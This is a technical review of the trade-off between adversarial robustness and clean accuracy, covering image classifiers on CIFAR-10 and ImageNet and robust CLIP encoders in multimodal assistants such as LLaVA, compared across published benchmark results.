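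In the experiments, a CIFAR-10 network reached about 87% clean accuracy and 47% robust accuracy, the latter about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. (The text calls the 87% an error rate, evidently by mistake.) On images of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. Both results fit the theorem, but it limits only robust accuracy, so a learner with too few examples could keep its clean accuracy and still fail under attack.

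Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that a shortage of data can also lower clean accuracy. This can happen even in a linear problem without noise, where one rule is perfect on both ordinary and altered inputs.

Adding a correctly labelled training example can increase a learner's error. Suppose the right answer equals a quantity A and doesn't depend on another quantity, B. Neither varies in the training examples, so a learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit them gives both a weight of 0. On new inputs, A has a variance of 1 and B a variance of 9, and the learner's average squared error is 1 because it ignores A. Now suppose the training data gains one altered example, correctly labelled, in which A, B and the answer all rise by 1. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ for A and ½ for B, which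 raise the error to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 2.5.

Unlabelled inputs solve the problem because they show that B varies much more than A. If the learner fits the altered example while changing its earlier predictions on the unlabelled inputs as little as possible, it gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1. The error drops to 0.1, well below its starting point. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method, robust self-training, never raises the ordinary error in noiseless linear problems. Yang and colleagues tried a version of it on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was at most 85%. But they used only labelled images, so they did not test the effect of unlabelled data, which the proof depends on.

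Adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer that reads a few labelled examples and then classifies a new input without retraining. The classes in the proof are overlapping bell curves, so an attacker can turn typical members of one class into typical members of the other. In CIFAR-10, photographs from different classes are much further apart, so a shortage of data is a more plausible explanation for the accuracy loss.

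### Too simple a model

A model can also be too simple to be both accurate and robust. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a task in which a model must predict a label, +1 or −1, from a long list of numbers. Each number equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The attacker may change every number by up to ½.

With 100,000 numbers, the sum almost always has the right sign, because it averages 2,000 in the right direction and chance moves it by only about 316. But the attacker can move it by 50,000. A classifier that adds up fewer numbers is harder to attack but less accurate. In the extreme case, it uses a single number and is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. Nakkiran proved that simple sums of this kind always have this trade-off. A slightly richer classifier avoids it by rounding every number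 to +1 or −1 before adding, which removes the attacker's changes completely.

Handwritten digits resemble this task because nearly all their pixels are black or white. Schmidt and colleagues found that a rounding step alone brought a network close to the best robust accuracy of the time on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.1. That may be why making a network robust lowers its accuracy so little on MNIST. Photographs contain many intermediate shades, so rounding would destroy much of the picture.

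In another of Nakkiran's examples, a robust classifier has to be enormously more complex than an ordinary one. One small number in the input indicates the correct label. The other numbers also determine the label, but only through a function so hard to compute that no program can do much better than guessing in less than exponential time. An ordinary classifier uses the small number and is always right. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute the function. The function is artificial, but image classifiers may well rely on similar shortcuts.

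Bubeck and Sellke estimated how many parameters smoothness requires in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Take a model with p parameters that fits n examples of dimension d more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Under fairly general conditions, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n·d / p)

A model can fit n examples with roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n·d, where d is the input dimension. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) concludes more generally that robust models need a lot of data and parameters.

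For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, n·d is about 154 million. Several robust networks trained on CIFAR-10 have more parameters than that and still lose accuracy, which suggests that size is not the only thing limiting them. This does not contradict the formula, which gives a minimum and applies only to models that memorise noisy labels.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The 47% that Schmidt and colleagues reported was the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2018. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has tracked progress since then with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The largest gains came from training on images generated by diffusion models, which learn to produce new images resembling their training data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), Huang, Chen and Lin compared results with up to 50 million generated images. In *Adversarial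 Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used up to 300 million. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches.

All robust accuracies in the table are for a perturbation budget of 8/255. The accuracies in the first two rows come from weaker attacks than AutoAttack, so they slightly overstate those systems' robustness.

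| System | Generated images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | none | about 87 | 47 | none |
| Yang and colleagues, TRADES | none | 84.5 | 48.6 | undefended network, same images, less compute |
| Huang and colleagues, plain baseline | none | 84.6 | 55.3 | robust networks |
| Huang and colleagues, baseline with generated images | 20 million | 92.4 | 67.3 | robust networks |
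| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.7 | 73.7 | robust networks; undefended "about 100%", unmatched |
| MeanSparse, as listed by Bunzel | not listed | 93.6 | 75.3 | best undefended model, 99.5%, unmatched |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 million | 95.8 | 75.0 | robust networks |
| Huang and colleagues, transformer | 50 million | 95.1 | 72.0 | robust networks |

Since 2018, clean accuracy has risen by roughly 9 points and robust accuracy by roughly 28, which would not be possible if the trade-off between them were fixed. When Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in 2026, the most robust entry was MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training, and no entry was newer than 2024.

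The generated images contain no new information about the world, because the diffusion model learned from CIFAR-10's own photographs. The data limit that Schmidt and colleagues proved applies to every learning method, including one that trains an image generator and then learns from its output. If such a method raises robust accuracy from 55% to 70%, the original photographs must have contained enough information to reach 70%, and the early networks failed to use it.

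In the best-controlled test of the generated images, Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer for the same number of steps and varied only the mixture of images. It reached 77.2% clean and 56.9% robust accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10's photographs alone, and 94.4% and 73.8% with nine generated images for every photograph. Transformers are known to overfit small datasets even without an attacker, so some of the 17-point gain in clean accuracy probably has nothing to do with robustness.

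More computing power also improved both clean and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer scored 94.4% clean and 71.3% robust. Training it three times as long raised these scores to 94.9% and 72.5%, and a larger transformer with five times the training reached 95.8% and 75.0%. Part of the earlier loss came from a poor setting. Raising β, a weight in TRADES, is supposed to increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy, but raising it from 3 to 6 lowered the smaller transformer's clean accuracy by 1.3 points and its robust accuracy by 0.6.

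The training method affects accuracy even when the photographs stay the same. Huang and colleagues added a term to adversarial training that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model. This raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% without any generated images. The benefit disappeared when they replaced the diffusion model with an encoder that had learned to classify noisy images. So at least 4.6 points of the clean accuracy the baseline lost came from the training method.

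It is harder to tell how much of the accuracy loss remains, because none of the studies in the table trained an undefended network with the same generated images and compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, so matching the compute would mean training the undefended network for far longer.

Bunzel's comparison by architecture does not solve this. It matches 41 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with undefended networks of identical architecture, whose published scores were 7.9 points higher on average. But the undefended networks were trained without generated images, while about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard used extra data. The true accuracy loss may therefore be larger than 7.9 points for some of the robust models.

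An unmatched comparison can make it look, misleadingly, as if robustness doesn't reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which divides a similar set of photographs into a hundred classes, Wu and colleagues' robust transformer has 82.5% clean accuracy, more than the 80.8% of a common undefended network on Bunzel's list. But the transformer was trained with generated images, which the older network didn't have, and the best undefended classifier scores 96.1%.

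No undefended classifier on Bunzel's list exceeds 99.5% on CIFAR-10, so Wu and colleagues' best transformer probably loses less than 4 points of accuracy, compared with 10 in Yang and colleagues' matched experiment. On CIFAR-100, the same reasoning shows only that the loss is probably less than about 14 points. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many photographs per class, and its classes are harder to tell apart, either of which could explain the larger gap.

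### How far can scale go?

To find out what more computing power would bring, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They fitted the results with a formula of the kind that developers use to plan language models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the combined loss on ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. Worse generated images raise both B and E, so adding more of them cannot fully make up for poor quality.

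The formula implied that the previous leading network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained with the same computing power on more images, scored about a point higher in robust accuracy. A larger run then reached the 73.7% in the table.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Getting close to that would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as the record run used. However, this forecast extrapolates far beyond the fitted data and assumes the same type of network. Wu and colleagues' transformer has since beaten the record by 1.3 points.

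Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the attack, rather than the networks, caused the ceiling, so three of them looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. They identified about 64% correctly. Assuming that people would get all the other attacked images right, human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The team classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few viewers could still recognise the original object. In 39% of these, most viewers made the same mistake as the network, for instance because the attack had made a horse look like a different animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The human estimate comes from only three viewers, all from one team. People might also do worse against an attack aimed at them, since this one targeted the network.

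This result qualifies the measurements of Yang and colleagues. No two photographs in CIFAR-10 are close enough for an attacker to turn one into the other, but an attacker can turn some photographs into images that people would put in another class. Such images limit robust accuracy without forcing any loss of clean accuracy, because they do not occur among ordinary photographs. A classifier could call both the horse and its altered copy "horse" and still classify every unaltered test image correctly. However, pushing robust accuracy towards 100% would mean training networks to ignore changes that people can see, which was the problem with the handwritten digits of Tramèr and colleagues.

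### ImageNet and a billion images

ImageNet is a harder test than CIFAR-10, although the usual budget there is only half as large, at 4/255.

Generated images have helped less on ImageNet. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains from earlier attempts as limited and reports that the training loss tended to oscillate and cause overfitting. Wu, Huang and colleagues added 4 million generated images, which raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points with one network and 0.9 with another. Matching the features of a diffusion model added about 2 more points to each. Clean accuracy still stayed below 77%, even though the networks started from DINOv3, a family of models pretrained on a very large image collection.

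Training on real images at a much larger scale made a bigger difference. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method they call AdvXL to train a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. The network learns from captions instead of class labels, by matching its vector for each image to a fixed text encoder's vector for the caption. Developers have since used such networks as the image encoders of multimodal assistants.

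| ImageNet classifier | Clean (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, adversarial training only | 71.9 | 49.4 |
| The same network with generated images and feature matching | 76.3 | 56.4 |
| MeanSparse, the most robust entry in Bunzel's data | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| AdvXL | 83.9 | 71.0 |
| Median undefended classifier | 82.6 | not listed |
| Best undefended classifier | 91.0 | not listed |

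AdvXL is more accurate and more robust than the leaderboard entry, and its clean accuracy is higher than that of the median undefended classifier. But unlike AdvXL, the median classifier did not learn from a billion images. Wang and colleagues compare their main results with earlier robust models, which shows how much scale improves robustness but not how much accuracy robustness takes away at that scale. The best undefended classifier, which also learned from images outside ImageNet, has a clean accuracy 7 points higher than AdvXL's. If an undefended counterpart of AdvXL could do little better than that, robustness lowers AdvXL's clean accuracy by at most about 7 points.

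Some of those points may come from shortcuts that made the training practical. AdvXL first trains on shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger ones. According to figures Wang and colleagues published with their code, the best model trained on 12 billion images at 84 pixels across, but only 45 million at 224 pixels or more. In a trial with a smaller network, shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels for the first stage cut computation by three quarters, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2 points.

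In the same trial, a trade-off remained when the size of the network and the dataset were fixed. With one attack step per image in the final stage, the smaller network reached 75.0% clean and 50.6% robust accuracy. Using three steps lowered clean accuracy to 73.0% and raised robust accuracy to 52.5%.

Scaling up ordinary training is no substitute for adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%. Some models with smaller, carefully chosen training sets beat models with far more data. The tests used random noise, masks, corrupted images and changes of style, which are much milder than an attack computed for a particular network.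 Under that kind of attack, Yang and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network classified every test image incorrectly.

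## What does a robust image encoder cost a multimodal assistant?

How much capability the assistant loses depends mostly on how the encoder was made robust. Developers usually make CLIP robust by briefly retraining it on ImageNet photographs, which can lower an assistant's score at reading text in pictures by a quarter or more. Encoders trained against attacks from the start, on web-scale collections of captioned images, reduce that score by about a tenth or less.

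Making an image encoder robust can harm an assistant in more ways than it can harm an image classifier. An ImageNet classifier only has to name one object, whereas an assistant's encoder has to pass on whatever a user may ask about, such as the words on a sign. The assistant's language model has also learned to interpret the vectors of one particular encoder, so changing that encoder can make its output harder for the model to interpret.

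### Four ways to retrain CLIP

Adversarial training often adds five to ten times as much computation, according to *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Most developers therefore fine-tune the finished CLIP encoder on ImageNet, which is tiny compared with CLIP's original training data.

TeCoA, the oldest of the four methods here, uses ImageNet's class labels. CLIP has a text encoder as well as an image encoder, and it can classify a photograph by comparing the image's vector with the vectors for captions such as "This is a photo of a dog". The attack looks for the pixel changes that most weaken the match with the right caption, and training adjusts the image encoder g to restore the match. Dong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, write the objective in roughly this form:

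minimise over g the average of [ max L(p(x + δ), c) over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here p is the list of probabilities that CLIP assigns to the thousand class names, and c is the correct class. The objective does not train the encoder to keep information that is irrelevant to telling the classes apart, such as the price on a shop sign.

FARE needs neither labels nor the text encoder. It tries to give the attacked image the same vector that the original encoder, g₀, gave the untouched one:

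minimise over g the average of [ max ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖² over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Because δ = 0 is one of the allowed changes, this also limits how far the vectors for ordinary images can drift. Sim-CLIP has a similar aim. It uses a "siamese" method, in which one network processes two versions of an image and training makes the two outputs more similar.

AdPO trains the encoder through an assistant's replies. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, attach CLIP's encoder to a small language model with 450 million parameters and ask it to describe both a photograph x and an attacked copy x′. Call the two descriptions y⁺ and y⁻. The first part of the loss comes from preference optimisation, a method that developers normally use to steer language models towards replies that people prefer:

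loss = −log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x′) / π₀(y⁻|x′)] )

Here π is the probability that the assistant gives a description, π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original assistant, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the assistant becomes more likely to give the good description for the clean image, or less likely to give the bad one for the attacked image. A second part of the loss falls when the assistant becomes more likely to give the good description for the attacked image. Training changes only the encoder's parameters, so developers can move the encoder to a larger assistant afterwards.

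### The price of compatibility

All four methods produce an encoder that fits into an existing assistant without further training, so the new encoder has to produce vectors that the existing language model can use. FARE and Sim-CLIP enforce this directly by keeping the new vectors close to the original encoder's. Malik and colleagues argue that this constraint limits how robust the encoder can become.

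The conflict is easiest to see with two invoices, a and b, that differ only in a faint decimal point, so that an attacker can turn either one into the same image z. If the original encoder gave them very different vectors, FARE asks for g(z) to be close to both, which is impossible:

‖g(z) − g₀(a)‖ + ‖g(z) − g₀(b)‖ ≥ ‖g₀(a) − g₀(b)‖

The encoder must miss at least one target by at least half the distance between them. Ordinary photographs are rarely this close together, so for most images the difficulty is practical. The new encoder has to match the original encoder's output at each image but stay nearly constant around it, where the original's output changes abruptly.

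Dong, Zhang and colleagues tested how encoder compatibility affects BLIP, an older model that captions images and matches them with text. With a FARE encoder swapped in, BLIP's caption score was 93.2 on clean images and 54.3 under attack. When they adversarially fine-tuned the target model instead, the scores were 98.1 and 58.7. The same change raised their own method's scores by 2.7 points on clean images and 3.6 under attack. Since both scores rose each time, some of the loss from a swapped encoder must come from its mismatch with the rest of the model, not from robustness itself.

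### Clean scores, task by task

Malik and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of encoders. They used LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model and tested it on 500 images from each of six datasets. COCO and Flickr30k test captioning. VQAv2 has general questions about photographs, OKVQA has questions that also require outside knowledge, VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken, and TextVQA has questions about text in photographs.

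FARE and Sim-CLIP start from CLIP and were adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The ViT-B/16 encoder was trained only on ImageNet, with adversarial training throughout. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are large AdvXL classifiers, adversarially trained on web-scale captioned images and then on ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP-L went through only the first of these two stages.

| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | OKVQA | VizWiz | TextVQA |
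|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 121.3 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 56.3 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 31.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 42.5 | 24.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 77.3 | 31.3 | 57.9 | 45.0 | 33.7 | 9.8 |
| AdvXL-H | 106.3 | 59.5 | 65.8 | 51.2 | 40.4 | 21.0 |
| AdvXL-G | 108.4 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 52.0 | 41.1 | 22.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 71.9 | 72.4 | 53.8 | 42.3 | 39.0 |

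The first two columns are caption scores and the rest are percentages. With 500 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences between rows mean little.

The largest loss is in reading text in images. With FARE, the assistant loses 28% of its TextVQA score, compared with 11% of its VQAv2 score and 7% of its OKVQA score. Many OKVQA questions require recognising the main object and knowing something about it, and the language model supplies that knowledge. FARE lowers the average score across the four question sets by 6 points, about half its point loss on TextVQA.

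The VizWiz score doesn't fall at all with FARE. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' own tests, it even rose, from 54.1 with undefended CLIP to 55.4 with FARE and 55.7 with TeCoA. A likely reason is that many of the photographs are too blurred or badly framed to answer the question from, and the dataset then counts "unanswerable" as correct. An encoder that captures less detail may lead the assistant to give that answer more often, which would offset some of its mistakes. Neither team tested this explanation.

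AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as the undefended CLIP encoder but scores 3.9 points (9%) lower on TextVQA. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, nearly matches CLIP on TextVQA, with a score of 42.3, and slightly exceeds it on COCO, with 122.7. But AdvXLCLIP-H has about twice as many parameters as CLIP. The robust assistant's TextVQA score rose 3.3 points from the L version to the H version, and an undefended encoder might gain as much from the extra size.

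Even the comparison at equal size is only partly matched. OpenAI trained CLIP on a private collection of 400 million image-caption pairs, while the AdvXLCLIP encoders learned from a different web-scale collection. An undefended encoder trained on AdvXLCLIP's images might read better than CLIP, and the loss from robustness would then be more than 3.9 points.

### What the loss buys

Malik and colleagues attacked each assistant in two ways. The simpler attack is a 100-step search for a change to the image that pushes the reply away from one correct answer. The stronger attack targets several correct answers in turn, then uses more precise arithmetic to attack the images that have not yet fooled the assistant. In the table, the 4/255 columns come from the simpler attack and the 8/255 columns from the stronger one. "Captions" averages two datasets, and "questions" averages four, including TextVQA.

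| Encoder | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255 | TextVQA, 4/255 | TextVQA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 9.6 | 1.1 | 14.0 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| FARE | 55.0 | 13.0 | 30.9 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 5.7 |
| Sim-CLIP | 49.4 | 11.2 | 28.0 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 4.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 36.6 | 7.3 | 26.1 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| AdvXL-H | 70.7 | 32.9 | 35.3 | 21.3 | 14.9 | 8.1 |
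| AdvXL-G | 73.6 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 22.4 | 17.3 | 9.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 81.5 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 25.9 | 29.5 | 16.4 |

AdvXLCLIP-L scores higher than FARE on both clean and attacked images on nearly every dataset. On TextVQA, FARE lowers clean accuracy by 11.9 points and scores 5.7 under the stronger attack, while AdvXLCLIP-L lowers clean accuracy by 3.9 points and scores 16.4. About 8 points of FARE's loss were therefore not needed to reach its level of robustness on this dataset.

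Dropping the compatibility constraint does not by itself explain the improvement, because the ViT-B/16 encoder has no such constraint either and does worse than FARE on almost everything. Malik and colleagues conclude that the encoder needs large-scale adversarial training on images with captions. They also found a way to predict which encoders will work well before building an assistant, using little compute. They trained a linear map from each robust encoder's vectors to CLIP's, then tested whether the mapped vectors could still classify images under a weak attack of 1/255. The AdvXL encoders did much better on this test than encoders that had learned only from ImageNet, and they also made better assistants.

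### Why ImageNet damages reading

The AdvXL rows suggest that training on ImageNet causes much of the loss in capability. According to Malik and colleagues, AdvXLCLIP-H is AdvXL-H without the last stage of training, which uses ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP-H scores 42.3 on clean TextVQA and 17.8 under the stronger attack, while AdvXL-H scores 21.0 and 8.1. The last stage therefore lowered both clean and robust accuracy rather than trading one for the other. The encoder was already robust before that stage, and learning to sort photographs into a thousand classes probably made it discard information about text.

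Wang, Xie and colleagues found the same pattern when they used encoders as classifiers. After TeCoA fine-tuning with a budget of 2/255, CLIP's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 80.1% on ImageNet, but fell from 77.9% to 50.2% at telling car models apart and from 62.6% to 26.0% on EuroSAT, a set of small satellite images. They suggest that the fine-tuned encoders overfit to ImageNet. Fine-tuning with FARE, which ignores the labels, lowered accuracy less on cars (to 70.5%) but about as much on satellite images (to 25.3%).

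The fine-tuning budget also affects capability. Liu, Gui and colleagues tested FARE in LLaVA with a budget of 2/255, and Wang, Xie and colleagues tested it with 4/255. The undefended assistants scored almost the same on TextVQA, 37.1 and 37.0, so the two set-ups are probably comparable. FARE scored 31.9 with the smaller budget and 26.2 with the larger one, while TeCoA scored 24.1 and 19.5.

### Training the assistant under attack

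A developer willing to retrain the assistant can also include adversarial examples in that training. Malik and colleagues did this in LLaVA's second training stage, with the encoder frozen.

The method failed when it started from undefended CLIP. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and average accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, with TextVQA falling to 24.5. The assistant gained no protection in return, because the stronger attack, at 8/255, still reduced both averages to zero. Adding attacks to the first training stage as well barely helped.

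A plausible explanation is that a small change to the pixels can make a fragile encoder produce almost any set of vectors. The language model then has to learn the right caption for vectors that may resemble a completely different picture, and it can lower its loss by relying less on the image. Freezing the encoder can't be the whole reason, because Wang, Xie and colleagues let the encoder learn at a twentieth of the normal rate during similar training and also report that a model built on ordinary CLIP "completely crashed".

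Training from AdvXLCLIP-L worked much better. Malik and colleagues report these averages:

| Assistant with AdvXLCLIP-L | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

They call the loss in clean performance "minimal". On questions, the assistant loses 2.4 points of clean accuracy and gains 4.3 points under the stronger attack, but on captions it loses twice as much as it gains.

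The loss also looks small because it is measured from an assistant that had already lost some capability by using a robust encoder. Compared with the undefended assistant, the caption score falls by 8.2 points and question accuracy by about 5. On TextVQA, accuracy falls from 42.9 to 36.3, a relative loss of 15%.

The caption figure may be too optimistic. The detailed results list clean scores of 112.8 on COCO and 64.8 on Flickr30k for the adversarially trained assistant. These average 88.8, but the reported average is 92.1. If the two scores are right and the reported average is wrong, adversarial training lowered the caption score by 7.3 points instead of 4.

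Letting the encoder learn during this training gave slightly better clean scores but cut the caption score under the stronger attack from 43.5 to 35.1. The encoder's robustness came from pretraining on a huge number of attacked images, and training on the much smaller instruction dataset seems to have weakened it.

Not every capability fell at this stage. POPE uses questions about whether a given object is in a picture to measure how often an assistant reports things that aren't there. Undefended CLIP scored 86.4, FARE 77.1 and AdvXLCLIP-L 83.4. Adversarial training then raised AdvXLCLIP-L's score to 84.8. Seeing whether a photograph contains a chair requires much less detail than reading the label on it, which may be why the robust assistant scored nearly as well as the undefended one on this test.

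### Attacks from the first day of training

Wang, Xie and colleagues went further and adversarially trained a new CLIP, called ΔCLIP, from scratch. They used DataComp-1B, a public collection of about a billion images, with half of the captions taken from the web and half written by an AI model. As with AdvXL, most of the training used shrunken images, with about 5.1 billion samples at 112 pixels across, followed by 512 million at 224 and 128 million at 336. The attack budget was 4/255 for the first two stages and 8/255 for the last. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

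They then built three versions of LLaVA around ΔCLIP, one with ordinary instruction tuning and two with adversarial instruction tuning at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. MME is a broad test of perception where higher scores are better. The undefended assistant's scores under attack come from a version with a 224-pixel encoder. The other figures in its row come from a version with a 336-pixel encoder.

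| Assistant | TextVQA, clean | VQAv2, clean | MME, clean | TextVQA, 8/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 46.1 | 76.6 | 1,511 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 27.1 | 67.8 | 1,293 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary tuning | 45.1 | 75.9 | 1,442 | 17.7 | 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP, tuning at 4/255 | 44.5 | 74.1 | 1,399 | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP, tuning at 8/255 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 1,326 | 22.5 | 52.4 |

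The third row is the best evidence so far that an assistant can become robust with little loss. TextVQA falls by 1 point and VQAv2 by less than 1, while MME falls by about 5%. Wang, Xie and colleagues say the gain in robustness comes at "little-to-no cost" on clean data.

This comparison has the same weakness as the one with AdvXLCLIP-H. ΔCLIP is larger than the undefended encoder and was trained on more images with richer captions. The comparison with FARE is also uneven, because FARE used 224-pixel images and ΔCLIP used 336-pixel ones. When Malik and colleagues retrained FARE at 336 pixels, it scored 31.0 on TextVQA, which is higher than 27.1 but still far below ΔCLIP's score.

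The resolution of the undefended encoder can change whether robustness appears to help or hurt reading. In a separate set of tests, Wang, Xie and colleagues used an undefended CLIP encoder at 224 pixels, and the assistant scored 37.0 on TextVQA. The ordinary-tuned ΔCLIP assistant scored 42.7, so robustness appears to improve reading by 5.7 points. It makes reading slightly worse when the comparison is with the undefended encoder at 336 pixels.

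The last three rows of the table are better matched, since they share an encoder and differ only in instruction tuning. The trade-off steepens as the budget grows. Going from ordinary tuning to a budget of 4/255 lowers the clean TextVQA score by 0.6 points and raises the attacked score by 1.7. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers the clean score by 5.6 points and raises the attacked score by 3.1. The strongest version's clean score is 16% lower than the undefended assistant's.

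ΔCLIP beats undefended CLIP at classifying car models (91.7% against 79.4%) and aircraft (40.3% against 33.3%), but on EuroSAT's satellite images it scores only 37.8% against CLIP's 61.4%. This drop is unexplained, but robust training is a more likely cause than training data. TeCoA and FARE also lost heavily on EuroSAT, while OpenCLIP, an undefended network with different training data, scores 62.3%, about the same as CLIP. Recognising a crop or a type of land from above may depend on faint textures that a robust encoder learns to ignore. Training data probably does explain ΔCLIP's low score on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. ΔCLIP scores 46.1% there and CLIP 77.5%, but OpenCLIP also scores only 46.5%.

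### Can better fine-tuning close the gap?

Few developers can afford to retrain CLIP on billions of attacked images, so researchers keep looking for cheaper methods. AdPO reports the smallest loss. In LLaVA, with fine-tuning at 2/255, it scores as follows (the attacks here have a budget of 4/255):

| Encoder | COCO, clean | VQAv2, clean | TextVQA, clean | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
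| CLIP, undefended | 115.5 | 74.5 | 37.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 66.9 | 24.1 | 30.3 | 8.8 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 71.7 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 9.1 |
| Sim-CLIP | 111.2 | 72.4 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 73.6 | 35.5 | 47.6 | 17.6 |

All five encoders have the same architecture and started from the same CLIP weights, and the defended ones trained on the same photographs with the same budget. This makes the comparison fairer than those with AdvXLCLIP-H and ΔCLIP. AdPO is more robust than FARE and loses fewer points on TextVQA (1.6 compared with 5.2).

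An ablation suggests that the training objective is the reason. When Liu, Gui and colleagues replaced AdPO's preference optimisation with direct adversarial training, the clean VQAv2 score fell from 73.6 to 66.3, and the score under a 2/255 attack fell from 52.3 to 42.2. Direct training put the clean score 8 points below the undefended model's, and about 7 of those points were avoidable without more images or a larger network.

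The extent of AdPO's protection is less certain. Malik and colleagues tested it with their stronger attack and found that it still did better than FARE, but that both were similarly limited. AdPO also remains weak against attacks that aim for false descriptions close to the truth. Liu, Gui and colleagues show failures in which an attacker made the assistant report that people walking in a street were "playing" and that a frisbee was a plate.

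Dong, Zhang and colleagues changed the labels that TeCoA uses. ImageNet's classes belong to a tree, in which a wolf is also a canine, a carnivore and a mammal. Their method places images and class names in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits branching structures, and looks for attacks that cause errors at several levels of the tree at once. They tested a small CLIP encoder as a classifier on 15 datasets. The undefended encoder averaged 64.9% accuracy on clean images, and the table gives its average after fine-tuning with each budget.

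| Fine-tuning budget | TeCoA | FARE | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 52.6 | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| 2/255 | 49.1 | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| 3/255 | 42.9 | 43.2 | 44.3 |
| 4/255 | 37.7 | 38.0 | 38.8 |

The choice of method matters much more at 1/255 than at 4/255. At 1/255, the hierarchical method loses less than 3 points and TeCoA loses 12, but at 4/255 every method loses about 26 or 27. A paper that tests only the smallest budget can therefore make it look as if a better objective has nearly solved the problem. However, these results come from a small encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet, and ΔCLIP shows that a large encoder with web-scale training can lose far less at 4/255 on most datasets.

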